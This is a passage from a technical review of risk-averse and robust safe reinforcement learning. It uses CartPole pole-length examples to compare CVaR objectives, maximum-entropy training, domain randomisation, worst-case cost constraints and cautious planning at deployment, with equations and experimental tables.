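where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the altered distribution $q$ is from the original. (The paper prints the factor before the divergence as the risk parameter itself, but its own definitions imply the reciprocal.) This adversary has no fixed cap and instead pays for every departure from the original probabilities. In the earlier example, count a failure as a loss of 450. With $\rho = 0.0049$, the adversary again raises the chance of failure to about 50%, for an expected loss of about 225, but pays about 105 for the change. The policy's score is therefore about 380 instead of 275. Osogami showed that the same trade-off holds step by step for transition probabilities, and extended the result to uncertain costs.

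Finding the policy that these theorems describe is a separate problem. Chow and colleagues proposed an algorithm that works backwards from later states to earlier ones while tracking the current risk level. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives a small counterexample in which the method selects an action with an estimated CVaR of 100 and a true CVaR of zero. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) traces such errors to weights that are the worst case at each step separately but don't combine into one worst case for the episode. It also proves that the method's estimate can never be lower than the true CVaR, so its errors always make a policy look safer than it is. The link between CVaR and robustness still holds, but a designer cannot assume that every algorithm named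 for CVaR provides that robustness.

### Why the longer pole is out of reach

All these adversaries multiply existing probabilities, so they cannot make an impossible outcome possible. Osogami's definitions explicitly require that any outcome with zero probability under the original dynamics also have zero probability under the altered ones. Godbout and Durand note the same property of the weights in CVaR.

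Standard CartPole is deterministic, so the only possible next state has a probability of one, and the adversary can only multiply that probability by one. The adversary can make awkward starting positions more common, and unlucky pushes too if the policy is random, but it cannot alter the physics, so the next state that a longer pole would produce still has a probability of zero. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, CVaR approaches the worst return that the short pole can produce.

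A policy that scores 500 from every starting position has a CVaR of 500 at every $\alpha$. The objective therefore gives all such policies the same value, even if one of them would drop a longer pole within a second. A risk-averse agent may happen to learn habits that suit the longer pole, such as correcting leans early, but the objective does not favour them.

Adding noise to the simulator solves the problem in theory but not in practice. Suppose random disturbances to the pole's angular velocity can take any value, so that every next state is possible. One push changes the standard pole's angular velocity by about 0.2 radians per second more than it changes that of a pole five times as long. Even if the typical disturbance is as large as that difference, a run of long-pole transitions uses up the budget for $\alpha = 0.2$ after about three steps on average, or 0.06 seconds. To cover 500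 steps, $\alpha$ would have to be around $10^{-109}$.

The more practical remedy is to simulate several pole lengths during training, so that a risk-averse objective can give extra weight to the poles that are harder to balance.

### Learning only from failures

Risk-averse training can also discard most of its data, even if the dynamics never change. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO run a batch of episodes and make the actions from the better ones more likely. The standard version for CVaR sorts the batch by return and learns only from the worst fraction $\alpha$. With 400 episodes and $\alpha = 0.05$, it uses only 20. A CVaR limit on cost has the same effect. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) calculates that only the worst fraction of the episodes contributes to the gradient of the constraint.

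Training on only the worst episodes wastes data, but a more serious problem is that training can stop altogether, as Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022) showed in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*. They call the cause "blindness to success". An agent may find a good strategy by chance, but the episodes in which it succeeds are not among the worst, so training never uses them.

The main example is a maze with a short route and a long route to a goal worth 16 points. Each step deducts one point, up to a total of 32. The short route crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard charges a random fee that averages 32 points. The short route has the better average return, since the expected fee is 6.4 points, but the long route has the better CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$.

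The standard CVaR method learned neither route reliably. Its agent sometimes took the long route in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of those episodes was ever among the worst 5%. In most updates, the agent met no guard, never reached the goal and scored exactly −32 in every one of the worst 5% of episodes. The method learns from differences in score among the worst episodes, so when their scores were identical, the gradient was zero.

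Greenberg and colleagues proved that an agent is unlikely to escape this trap by luck. If the worst fraction $\beta$ of a policy's episodes all have the same return, and $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, then the probability that training gets going again within $n$ updates is at most

$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}$$

where $N$ is the number of episodes per batch. With $\alpha = 0.05$, $\beta = 0.25$ and batches of 400, the probability over a million updates is below one in ten million. Larger batches make it smaller still.

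One solution separates bad luck from bad decisions. Training starts with $\alpha = 1$, so that every episode counts, and gradually lowers it to the target, while a sampler makes difficult conditions, such as an expensive guard, more frequent. In the maze, with the gradual schedule alone, the agent took the risky short route. With the sampler alone, it did not learn from its successful episodes. With both, it learned the long route. The sampler requires some control over the training conditions, which a simulator usually allows.

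In a second task, with $\alpha = 0.01$, an agent follows an erratic car that occasionally brakes hard. The agent trained with the standard CVaR method kept an excessive distance and had a worse CVaR than an ordinary agent that ignored risk. The improved method reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with both. In a third task, an agent rents servers to handle user requests. The standard CVaR agent paid for eight servers at all times, while the improved one kept five and added more when demand peaked. The improved method optimised the same CVaR objective and found better policies, so the objective did not cause the standard agents' excess caution.

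Another way to keep the successful episodes is to cap their returns. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) trains on every episode but treats any return above a cap as equal to the cap. The agent still learns that success is better than failure, but gains nothing from taking risks to improve a return that already reaches the cap. The paper proves that the right cap gives the same optimal policy as CVaR. In a harder version of the guarded maze, none of six runs with the standard method reached the goal, while all six with the cap learned the safe route. However, the right cap is usually unknown, and results in the mazes depended heavily on the minimum cap the designers allowed.

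*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) adds a second learning signal that uses all the episodes. In one test, similar to CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 300 steps, and the reward becomes very noisy when the cart moves more than 0.01 to the right of centre. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and 20 episodes per update, the standard method learned from only four of the 20. It avoided the noisy region well but learned slowly. Return capping learned quickly but did not avoid the region consistently. Averaged over ten runs, the new method learned quickly and also avoided the region well.

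These experiments tested agents under the conditions they had trained for, so they are not evidence about transfer, but they do affect how to interpret such evidence. If a risk-averse agent fails to balance a longer pole, it may not have finished learning to balance the short one. EPOpt, the risk-averse method that Packer and colleagues tested, at least began with a crude version of the gradual schedule. Without such a warm-up, a risk-averse agent can learn less than a risk-neutral one from the same number of training episodes.

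### Rewarding random actions

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning changes the objective in a different way, and it does offer some protection against new dynamics. It rewards the agent for acting unpredictably, which at first seems the opposite of caution. At each step it adds $\kappa\,\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ to the reward, where $\kappa$ is a weight and $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, which measures how random its choice of action is. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is the best-known algorithm of this type.

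Researchers had long suspected that such agents were robust. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) had already linked maximum-entropy training to robustness against changes in the reward. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, extended the link to dynamics. With $J$ for the expected total reward plus entropy, $\kappa = 1$ and episodes of $T$ steps, their theorem is

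$$\min_{\tilde p \in \tilde{\mathcal{P}}} J(\pi; \tilde p, r) \;\ge\; \exp\big(J(\pi; p, \bar r) + \log T\big), \qquad \bar r = \tfrac{1}{T}\log r + \mathcal{H}[s' \mid s, a]$$

The left side is the agent's worst result over a set $\tilde{\mathcal{P}}$ of altered dynamics. The right side depends only on the training dynamics $p$, so an agent that increases it in training also raises its guaranteed minimum performance under those altered dynamics. The theorem requires a reward $r$ that is always positive and dynamics with finite entropy.

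The agent must also train on $\bar r$ instead of $r$. The logarithm in $\bar r$ makes low rewards count for more, as risk-averse objectives do, and its second term gives more reward in states where the outcome of an action is random. A designer usually needs a model of the dynamics to calculate that term, unless the randomness is the same everywhere. Eysenbach and Levine stress that training on $r$ does not make an agent robust with respect to $r$.

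The altered dynamics $\tilde p$ belong to the set if

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \log \iint \frac{p(s' \mid s_t, a)}{\tilde p(s' \mid s_t, a)}\, da\, ds'\Big] \le \varepsilon$$

This fraction is the inverse of the one that CVaR limits. Under CVaR, new dynamics can remove old outcomes but cannot add any. Under this condition, they can add outcomes that never occurred in training, as long as the old ones remain reasonably likely. A longer pole violates both conditions because it replaces the single old outcome of each push with a different one. CartPole's physics also fails the requirement of finite entropy because it is continuous and has no randomness.

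For agents with a fixed list of actions, $\varepsilon$ is at least $T$ times the policy's average entropy, so a more random policy has a larger set. In the paper's example of a system with one-dimensional states and noisy dynamics, the variance of the noise doubles and every next state shifts by $b$. The set includes this change only if $b^2/2 + 5.6 \le \varepsilon$, so if $\varepsilon$ is below 5.6, the set excludes the change even when $b = 0$.

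Eysenbach and Levine supported the theorem with experiments on simulated robots. In one task, a robot arm learned to push a puck to a goal, and a wall then appeared in the way. The ordinary agent had learned a single route and almost always hit the wall. The maximum-entropy agent had learned many routes, and some of them still worked. In another task, the robot had to fit a peg into a hole, and Eysenbach and Levine searched for the most harmful displacement of the hole. Both agents succeeded nearly every time when the displacement was small. Only the maximum-entropy agent coped with 1.5 or 2 centimetres, and neither coped with more.

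In the test most relevant to a longer pole, the masses of the robot's parts changed after training, and an agent with a large entropy weight did at least as well as two methods designed for robustness. In another test, the puck was knocked aside mid-episode. Of several agents that differed only in their entropy weight, only the one with the largest weight withstood the stronger knocks. This is the clearest evidence for the effect of randomness, because the comparisons with ordinary agents also involved a different learning algorithm.

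The walls and moved holes resemble the gusts in the gridworld experiment by Jiang and colleagues. The agent needs a different route, but its movements work as before. The theorem doesn't strictly cover walls, because they make some old movements impossible. The practical benefit seems to come from knowing several ways to do the task.

Later work has found a drawback to maximum-entropy training. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) compared SAC with PPO on six control tasks. SAC did worse at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot, but better on the other three tasks, including the one-legged Hopper. SAC learned to fly the quadrotor in a simulator with simplified physics but failed with realistic physics.

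In a small example from the same paper, an entropy bonus leads an agent to choose the worse of two states. The agent chooses a state and then picks a number between −1 and 1. In the good state, numbers between −0.1 and 0.1 earn 1 point and all others lose 20. In the bad state, every number loses 1 point. With an entropy weight of $\kappa = 1$ and no discounting, the good state is worth about $1 + \ln 0.2 = -0.61$, because the agent has to be precise there. The bad state is worth $-1 + \ln 2 = -0.31$, because the agent can act completely at random there without losing more points, so the agent chooses it. Balancing near the point of no return also requires a narrow range of actions, so a large entropy weight could be harmful there.

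### What a penalty on risk might remove

A safety penalty usually lowers the expected return of random actions, since some of them end in a violation. Training then makes the policy more predictable, which shrinks the guaranteed size of the set, by the result above. A CartPole agent that pushes left or right with equal probability has an entropy of 0.69 per step, or 347 over 500 steps. One that makes the same choice 99% of the time has an entropy of 0.056 per step, or 28 over 500 steps. These figures only illustrate the scale, because the theorem does not apply to CartPole.

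Randomness may nevertheless help an agent prepare for a longer pole. If a fifth of its pushes go the wrong way, its average push has only 60% of full strength. A weaker push slows the pole's response much as extra length does, so practising with unreliable pushes is, on average, a little like practising with a longer pole. A penalty that eliminates wrong pushes would also eliminate this practice. However, the agent does not learn from unreliable pushes that a longer pole needs more room. To imitate a pole five times as long, two pushes in five would have to go the wrong way, and it is doubtful that any policy could balance the short pole under those conditions.

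Caution and randomness can also coexist. In a navigation task, Eysenbach and Levine placed costly regions near the start of the route and open space after them. The maximum-entropy agent acted predictably beside the costly regions and more randomly once it had passed them, and it often got round a new obstacle in the open space. When they added the same amount of noise everywhere to an ordinary agent's actions, that agent could also get round the obstacle, but only by straying into the costly regions. A penalty may therefore do little harm if it removes randomness only where random actions are dangerous. In CartPole, a wrong push matters little while the pole is nearly upright but a great deal when it is close to falling. A penalty on large leans would leave some randomness while the pole is nearly upright, unless the penalty were heavy enough to make every push predictable.

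## Training for safety across a range of dynamics

Training an agent on several simulated pole lengths can prepare it for a long pole in a way that risk-averse training in one simulator cannot. There is good evidence that this variety helps agents perform well and stay within safety limits, but designers have to choose which changes to train for.

### Randomising the simulator

The simplest way to train across a range of dynamics is domain randomisation. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws physical parameters such as mass, friction or pole length from a range the designer has chosen. The agent usually doesn't observe these values, and it trains to maximise its average return over all the draws.

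A policy can have a high average score and still fail under some dynamics. Suppose the simulator draws one of five pole lengths with equal probability. Policy A scores 500 on each of the four shortest poles and 50 on the longest, an average of 410. Policy B scores 400 on all five. Domain randomisation favours policy A because it optimises the average score.

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, applied conditional value at risk (CVaR) to the draws instead. This is the method that Packer and colleagues later tested on CartPole. Its objective is

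$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{p\sim\mu}\big[\,J_r(\pi;p)\;\big|\;J_r(\pi;p)\le y_\epsilon\,\big]$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution from which the simulator draws its parameters $p$, $J_r(\pi;p)$ is the policy's expected return with those parameters, and $y_\epsilon$ is the return that separates the worst fraction $\epsilon$ of draws from the rest. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, policy A scores 50 and policy B scores 400.

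This avoids the limit on risk aversion in a single simulator. With only the shortest pole, policy A would earn 500 in every episode and policy B 400, so A would have the higher CVaR at every risk level. Once the simulator also produces episodes with long poles, CVaR's imaginary adversary can make them up to $1/\epsilon$ times as common. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the adversary can make every episode use the longest pole, but it still can't introduce a sixth length.

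The algorithm runs one episode per draw and learns only from the worst fraction of episodes. An episode can fall in that fraction because of an unlucky start rather than difficult physics, so the algorithm only approximates the objective. Rajeswaran and colleagues added the warm-up mentioned earlier because learning was unstable without it.

They tested the method on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Policies trained with a single torso mass of 3, 6 or 9 fell over when the mass was even slightly different. A policy trained with $\epsilon = 0.1$ on masses with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5 hopped well at every mass tested. This comparison doesn't show how much CVaR contributed, because the fixed-mass policies lacked both the variation and the risk aversion.

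### A cost limit for the worst case

EPOpt protects the return and has no separate cost. To protect a cost limit in the same way, a designer can require it to hold for every set of dynamics in an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}} J_r(\pi;p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{p'\in\mathcal{P}} J_c(\pi;p') \le d$$

This is the robust constrained problem. The reward and cost terms use separate symbols for the dynamics because the worst case for reward may not be the worst case for cost. For example, a heavy robot may walk slowly, while a light one may exceed a joint speed limit.

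An algorithm for this problem therefore keeps two value estimates, one for the worst-case return and one for the worst-case cost:

$$V_r(s) = r + \gamma \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_p[V_r(s')], \qquad V_c(s) = c + \gamma \max_{p\in\mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_p[V_c(s')]$$

It updates the policy to increase $V_r - \lambda V_c$ and raises the penalty weight $\lambda$ whenever the worst-case cost exceeds the limit, even if the cost under the training dynamics is well below that limit.

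In the earlier example of the agent that chooses a speed, this only reproduces a stricter limit, because the slipperiest road is always the worst case.

In the pole example, an ordinary constraint, however strict its limit, could not separate two policies that differ only in whether the cart will leave the half-metre band to save a falling pole. If the uncertainty set includes a five-metre pole, the policy that keeps the cart in the band has the higher worst-case cost, so training favours the policy that lets it leave.

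The two recursions rest on a strong assumption called rectangularity. The minimum and the maximum are taken separately at every step, so the pole may be one metre long at one step and five metres long at the next, whichever is worse, although a real pole's length stays fixed. A policy that meets the limit against such an adversary also meets it for every fixed pole in the set, but it may give up reward to guard against combinations that cannot happen. EPOpt avoids this because it keeps the same parameters throughout each simulated episode.

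### Worst-case cost in practice

In *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, Mankowitz and colleagues at DeepMind trained ordinary constrained agents on ten tasks until each agent solved its task and met its cost limit on average. They then changed the dynamics without retraining the agents. As the changes grew, returns fell and costs rose further above the limit, in CartPole as well as in two- and four-legged walking robots.

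The team then compared robust and ordinary agents on six tasks. Three used the version of CartPole in which the agent must swing the pole up from below. These tasks changed the cart's friction, the hinge's friction or the pole's mass, but not the pole's length. The cost was the number of steps on which the pole was nearly upright but moving too fast. The other three tasks changed the length of a walking robot's torso, thigh or shin.

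Each uncertainty set had three members, the training dynamics and two variants. As in the earlier experiment with longer poles, the agent acted only under the training dynamics. The team tested the agents on nine or ten other values per task. Of these 55 values, 39 required the agents to extrapolate beyond the range of the uncertainty set.

The table gives averages over all six tasks and all the unseen dynamics for two learning algorithms, D4PG and DMPO. The overshoot is how far the average cost exceeded the limit, or zero if it did not exceed it. The highest possible return was 1,000.

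| What training guarded against | Return, D4PG | Overshoot, D4PG | Return, DMPO | Overshoot, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost under the training dynamics only | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| The same, plus worst-case return | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
| Worst-case cost | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
| Worst-case return and worst-case cost | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |

Training for the worst-case return did almost nothing for safety. The improvement came from training for the worst-case cost, which did not reduce return on the unseen dynamics. The margins of error are wide, about 0.05 for each overshoot, but the same pattern appears with both algorithms. An overshoot of 0.10 is still bad, because the limit itself was only 0.1 or slightly more on five of the six tasks.

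The penalty weights help explain the difference. On the two-legged robot with altered thighs, the ordinary agents soon kept their cost within the limit under the training dynamics, and their penalty weight quickly fell to zero. Training then no longer penalised cost, and these agents did poorly on unfamiliar thighs. The robust agents' weight stayed above zero because their estimated worst-case cost still exceeded the limit, even though their actual cost in training did not.

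Those robust agents also met the limit on the unfamiliar thighs. Their costs were far below it, which the team acknowledged may be overly conservative. They suggested a milder version that uses the average return over the set but still the worst cost. It did nearly as well overall, with a return of 723 and an overshoot of 0.12, but tended to do worse when the changes were large.

In the example of the pole that leaves its band, acting only under the training dynamics limits what the agent can learn about longer poles. The simulator can generate one step with a five-metre pole from any state the agent visits. But if the agent never drives the cart past half a metre with the short pole, it gets no such steps from beyond that point and can only guess what happens there. Domain randomisation doesn't have this problem because the agent plays whole episodes with the long pole.

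### Altering the data instead of the simulator

The methods above need a simulator whose physics a designer can change. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, removed that requirement by altering the recorded data. If an action moved the agent from state $s$ to state $s'$, they pretend that it led instead to

$$\tilde{s}' = s + (s' - s)(1 + x)$$

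with a separate random $x$ between −20% and 20% for each number in the state. They draw five such outcomes for each step and rank them by how bad the future looks from there. By the formula for their risk measure, the worst of the five counts for 46% of the cost estimate and the best for 6%. The risk aversion applies to uncertainty about the dynamics, while chance within one environment still enters as an ordinary average.

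This suits the pole surprisingly well because, in the small-angle equation given earlier, lengthening the pole divides every change in its angular velocity by the same factor and barely affects the cart's movement. A value of −20% for the angular velocity therefore approximates a pole 25% longer. A pole five times as long would need −80%.

*Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues, 2023) replaced the random alterations with the most harmful ones in an uncertainty set. The set contains all dynamics within a certain optimal-transport cost of the training dynamics. This cost measures how far the next states have to move to turn the training dynamics into the altered ones. By this measure, CartPole with a slightly longer pole is close to the standard version, so the set makes sense even for a deterministic system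 like this, where total-variation distance and CVaR's adversary are of no use.

Queeney and colleagues proved that the worst dynamics in this set can be found by moving each recorded next state. They trained two small networks to make these changes, one to minimise the estimated future return and the other to maximise the estimated future cost. The changes averaged 2% and never exceeded 4%. They affected only the value estimates, so the agent acted without interference.

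Both methods were tested on the same five tasks, with five training runs each and a limit of 100 on the cost of a 1,000-step episode. One task was CartPole swing-up, with a cost for every step the cart spent outside a permitted stretch of track. Agents trained with a pole of length 1 and were tested with lengths from 0.75 to 1.25. This resembles the example of the half-metre band, but with a much smaller change in length. The other tasks changed the torso of a walking robot. Rewards and costs in the table are relative to ordinary constrained training.

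| Training method | Safe test cases | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary constrained training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomisation, right parameter | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomisation, wrong parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Random alterations, plain average | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Random alterations, risk-averse | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Optimal-transport alterations | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |
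| Adversary takes over 5% of actions | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| Adversary takes over 10% of actions | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 |

Random alterations raised the share of safe cases from 51% to 74% even with a plain average, and risk aversion added another six points. The adversary that controlled 10% of the actions produced policies about as safe as those from the optimal-transport method, but it caused more violations during training and lowered the reward.

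The optimal-transport result is striking because the alterations in training were at most 4%, much smaller than a 25% increase in pole length. This is plausibly because the networks make the most harmful alteration at every step, whereas a longer pole is often no worse than a shorter one. Training on small changes chosen to do harm may therefore prepare an agent as well as training on larger changes that are not. But the guarantee covers only the small changes, and success beyond them has been shown only empirically, on these five tasks.

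Domain randomisation did well only when the designer varied the parameter that changed in the tests. In the "wrong parameter" version of CartPole, training varied the pole's mass while the tests varied its length. The resulting policies broke the limit in more test cases than policies trained without any variation.

Queeney and colleagues also compared two ordinary constrained methods with no protection against changed dynamics. One, CRPO, switches to reducing the safety cost as soon as the policy exceeds its limit, and its policies met the limit for 97% of training. The other adjusts a penalty weight slowly, and its policies met the limit for only 85% of training. Under altered dynamics, however, the slower method was safe in 62% of test cases and CRPO in 51%. Queeney and colleagues suggest that unsafe exploration may have helped the slower method. This is a rare hint in favour of the stronger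 claim, that caution in training makes transfer worse. The evidence is weak because only one of the five tasks showed a meaningful difference, and the two methods differ in more than how cautious they are.

### Limiting the worst moment

A limit on total cost allows a step with very high cost if the rest of the episode has low cost. In *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) instead limited the peak cost, the largest single cost in an episode, under the worst dynamics in an uncertainty set.

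They showed that training with an adjustable penalty weight may fail to find the best policy for this kind of limit. In their example, the agent can stop, which earns 4 points and ends the episode without cost, or continue, which earns 8 points at a cost of 0.5. The expected peak cost may not exceed 0.4, and the discount factor is 0.9. The best policy stops with probability 0.2 at each step and earns 25.7 points. No penalty weight leads to this policy, because for any given weight the agent does best either to stop at once, for 4 points, or never to stop, for 80 points and a peak cost above the limit.

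The example applies only if the agent makes a new random choice at every step. An agent that chose once per episode, and never stopped in 80% of episodes, would earn 64.8 points within the same limit. Standard policies do choose anew at each step, though, so they face the problem. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues proposed an alternative that minimises the cost while the policy is over the limit and maximises the reward once it is not.

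They tested it on a CartPole task in which the agent can choose any push up to the standard strength. The cost is the cart's distance from the centre whenever that exceeds 1 unit, and 10 if the episode ends before step 450. The limit on peak cost is 2. Gravity varied randomly, with a spread of 0.5 in the robust agent's training and 2.0 in the tests. The robust agent had a peak cost of zero. An agent trained with the same objective but without varying gravity also stayed under the limit, while an agent with an ordinary penalty weight exceeded it.

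The result is less informative about transfer than it sounds. The agent with the penalty weight had already exceeded the limit in training, so its failure in the tests was not a failure to generalise. Changing gravity is also a milder test than changing the pole's length. By the equations for the standard pole, the cart needs 0.24 metres of room when the pole leans by 0.2 radians. Raising gravity by 2 increases this to 0.26 metres, while making the pole five times as long increases it to 1.2 metres. On a second task, with a simulated running robot, the robust agent again stayed under its limit, but gravity varied less in the tests than in training.

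Strict limits may also fail more suddenly than limits on a total. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, note that a policy that always stays in its safe region under simplified dynamics may leave it under the full dynamics. They address this by reducing the dynamics shift. They train a drone's policy as if the drone could tilt instantly to any angle, and at deployment a conventional controller makes the real drone follow the angles the policy outputs. They prove a bound on how much the probability of staying safe can fall, which depends on how closely the controller follows those angles.

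### From simulators to real robots

All the experiments so far transferred policies from one simulation to another. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained policies for two real robots entirely in simulation and required them to meet their cost limits without any practice on the hardware.

Their starting point is that domain randomisation can underestimate the real cost, even with accurate simulators. Suppose one action leads to a rewarding but costly state with probability 0.55 in every simulator, and another does so with probability 0.50. If the cost limit allows exactly 0.55, training chooses the first action. If the real probabilities are 0.60 and 0.55, that policy breaks the limit, although the second action would have met it. Weighting the simulators differently would not help, because they all make the same small error.

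The paper bounds the real cost by

$$J_c^{\text{real}} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J_c^{\xi}\big] + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[D_W(\hat p_\xi, p^{\text{real}})\big]$$

Here $\xi$ is the simulator's parameters, and $D_W$ is the Wasserstein distance, an optimal-transport cost, averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation. The constant $L$ limits how sharply the expected future cost can change between states. Because the Wasserstein distance accounts for how close states are, this bound avoids the main flaw of the total-variation bound, but a large $L$ still makes it very loose for a pole that is nearly unrecoverable.

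Because nobody can calculate the distance to the real dynamics without data from the real robot, SPiDR uses the differences between simulators' predictions as a stand-in. At each step of training, it runs the same action from the same state in several simulators with different parameters, measures the variance $v$ of the next states, and trains on the cost $c + \lambda v$, where $\lambda$ here is a fixed weight. In CartPole, the predictions of simulators with different pole lengths differ most when the pole's angular velocity is changing fast, so the penalty would encourage gentle handling.

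SPiDR met the cost limit on a remote-controlled race car (five trials) and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot (ten trials). Policies trained with plain domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both robots. Caution did not reduce performance much, and it improved performance on the car because the faster policies overshot their target. With Queeney and Benosman's risk-averse method, the Go1 followed its commands in only about 12% of trials and fell in the rest, although As and colleagues ran the method with its default settings, which may not suit that robot.

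In simulation, SPiDR met the limit on all six benchmark tasks, but neither ordinary constrained training nor domain randomisation did. Eight simulators were enough to measure the disagreement and added little to the training time. SPiDR also met the limit on a swing-up CartPole task in which the policy received only small greyscale images.

The proof that SPiDR is safe requires the penalty to be at least as large as the true effect of the mismatch. Disagreement among the simulators cannot guarantee this, because simulators that share an error agree with one another, as in the example with two actions. The paper's theory includes a separate term for mismatch that the disagreement does not capture, and assumes that this term is small.

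### Choosing the set

Every method in this section requires the designer to make a choice that cannot be checked against the training data: which parameters to vary, how large to make the alterations, or how much weight to give disagreement. Designers usually base this choice on their knowledge of the system. A wrong guess can do harm, as it did for the CartPole agents that were trained to handle a change in mass but then faced a change in length.

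Widening the set of dynamics can make an agent perform worse or act too cautiously. In the experiments on longer poles, a robust agent that prepared for poles far longer than those tested did worse than one that prepared for lengths close to those tested. With SPiDR, a larger penalty leaves fewer policies within the limit, and the agent may avoid places that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation.

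If the uncertainty set keeps growing, eventually no policy can satisfy the constraints for every pole in it. In the half-metre band example, suppose the designer allows no cost for either leaving the band or dropping the pole. By the earlier equations, a cart with an unlimited push can save a pole of up to about 7.3 metres from the worst starting state that Gymnasium allows. If the uncertainty set contains a longer pole, the problem has no solution. An algorithm that adjusts a penalty weight will not report this. It will keep raising the weight, and the agent will become more and more cautious with every pole, including the short one.

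With a wide set, a single policy must also control poles that need different treatment. In the earlier example of a pole swinging back towards vertical, the short and long poles needed opposite pushes, so a policy that uses only the four observed numbers will get one of them wrong. A policy with a memory could work out the length from how the pole responded to the last few pushes. As and colleagues acknowledge that the best policy under domain randomisation may in theory need such a memory, but they trained policies without one for simplicity.

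## Being cautious at deployment instead of during training

A designer can also let the agent crash freely in a simulator, under many different dynamics, and make it cautious only when it chooses actions at deployment, where a crash would matter. Its experience then has none of the gaps that safe exploration leaves, and it does not learn a habit like the half-metre limit during training. However, the agent must predict the effects of its actions under new dynamics when it knows least about them.

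### Planning for the worse half of the forecasts

In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) compare this approach to how an experienced driver handles a rental car, going slowly and taking wide turns until she knows how it responds. Their method, CARL, first trains the agent in environments where safety is not a concern and a catastrophe usually doesn't end the episode. The agent then enters a target environment, where a catastrophe ends the episode immediately.

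CARL chooses actions by planning with a learned model of the dynamics. The model is an ensemble of neural networks, each of which maps a state and an action to a probability distribution over the next state. The planner generates many candidate sequences of actions and simulates each one repeatedly through the ensemble, which gives a set of predicted rewards $r_1, \dots, r_N$ for each sequence. An ordinary planner of this kind picks the sequence with the highest average reward, carries out its first action, and plans again from the resulting state.

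Each training episode uses a randomly drawn environment with, for example, a new pole length, but the length isn't an input to the networks. Their predictions therefore spread over what any of the training poles might do. In the target environment, this spread represents epistemic uncertainty about the pole in use, and CARL can account for it with either of two rules.

The first rule scores a sequence $A$ by its worst predicted outcomes:

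$$R_\gamma(A) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\; r_i \le \upsilon_{100-\gamma}} r_i$$

Here $\upsilon_k$ is the $k$-th percentile of the predicted rewards, and $\gamma$ sets the degree of caution from 0 to 100. Zhang and colleagues used $\gamma = 50$, so only the worse half of the predicted rewards counts. Apart from a constant factor, this is the conditional value at risk of the predicted rewards. Suppose one sequence has a predicted reward of 100 in eight simulations out of ten and 20 in the other two, while a second sequence has 75 in all ten. The first has the better average, 84 against 75, but its worse half averages only 68, so the cautious planner chooses the second.

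The second rule subtracts a penalty for predicted catastrophes:

$$R_\lambda(A) = R(A) - \lambda\, g(A)$$

where $R(A)$ is the ordinary average and $g(A)$ adds up the predicted probabilities of catastrophe along the path. These probabilities come from networks trained on states labelled safe or unsafe. If $g$ is 0.2 for the first sequence and zero for the second, a weight of 100 lowers the first score to 64, and the planner chooses the second sequence. With a weight of 10, the first score is 82 and the planner still takes the risk. Somebody has to choose $\lambda$, as with any fixed penalty weight, but the designer can change it without retraining anything.

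Unlike an agent trained with a risk-averse objective in a single simulator, CARL makes its forecasts with networks trained on data from many poles, so the forecasts can include some of what a different pole would do. As the agent acts, CARL adds the new data to the pretraining data and continues to train the dynamics model. The forecasts become narrower, and the difference between the cautious planner and the ordinary one shrinks.

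### Caution that moves the cart further

In their CartPole test, Zhang and colleagues pretrained the agent on pole lengths between 0.4 and 0.8, then tested it at 0.6, which is within that range, and at 0.3, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5. They counted it as a catastrophe if the pole fell below the cart or the cart ran off the end of the rail. Each agent had ten episodes to adapt to its new pole. The results are averages over ten runs, using the reward from each run's best episode.

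The most useful baseline for CARL is an ordinary planner that had the same pretraining and also kept updating its model, but planned for the average reward. At familiar pole lengths, CARL with the catastrophe penalty did slightly worse than this planner, as expected, since forecasts there are accurate and there is little need for caution. At unfamiliar lengths, the ordinary planner's reward dropped sharply, and CARL did better. An agent trained against an adversary that pushed the pole was competitive with CARL, but it needed 20 times as much pretraining and did worse than CARL on the longest poles.

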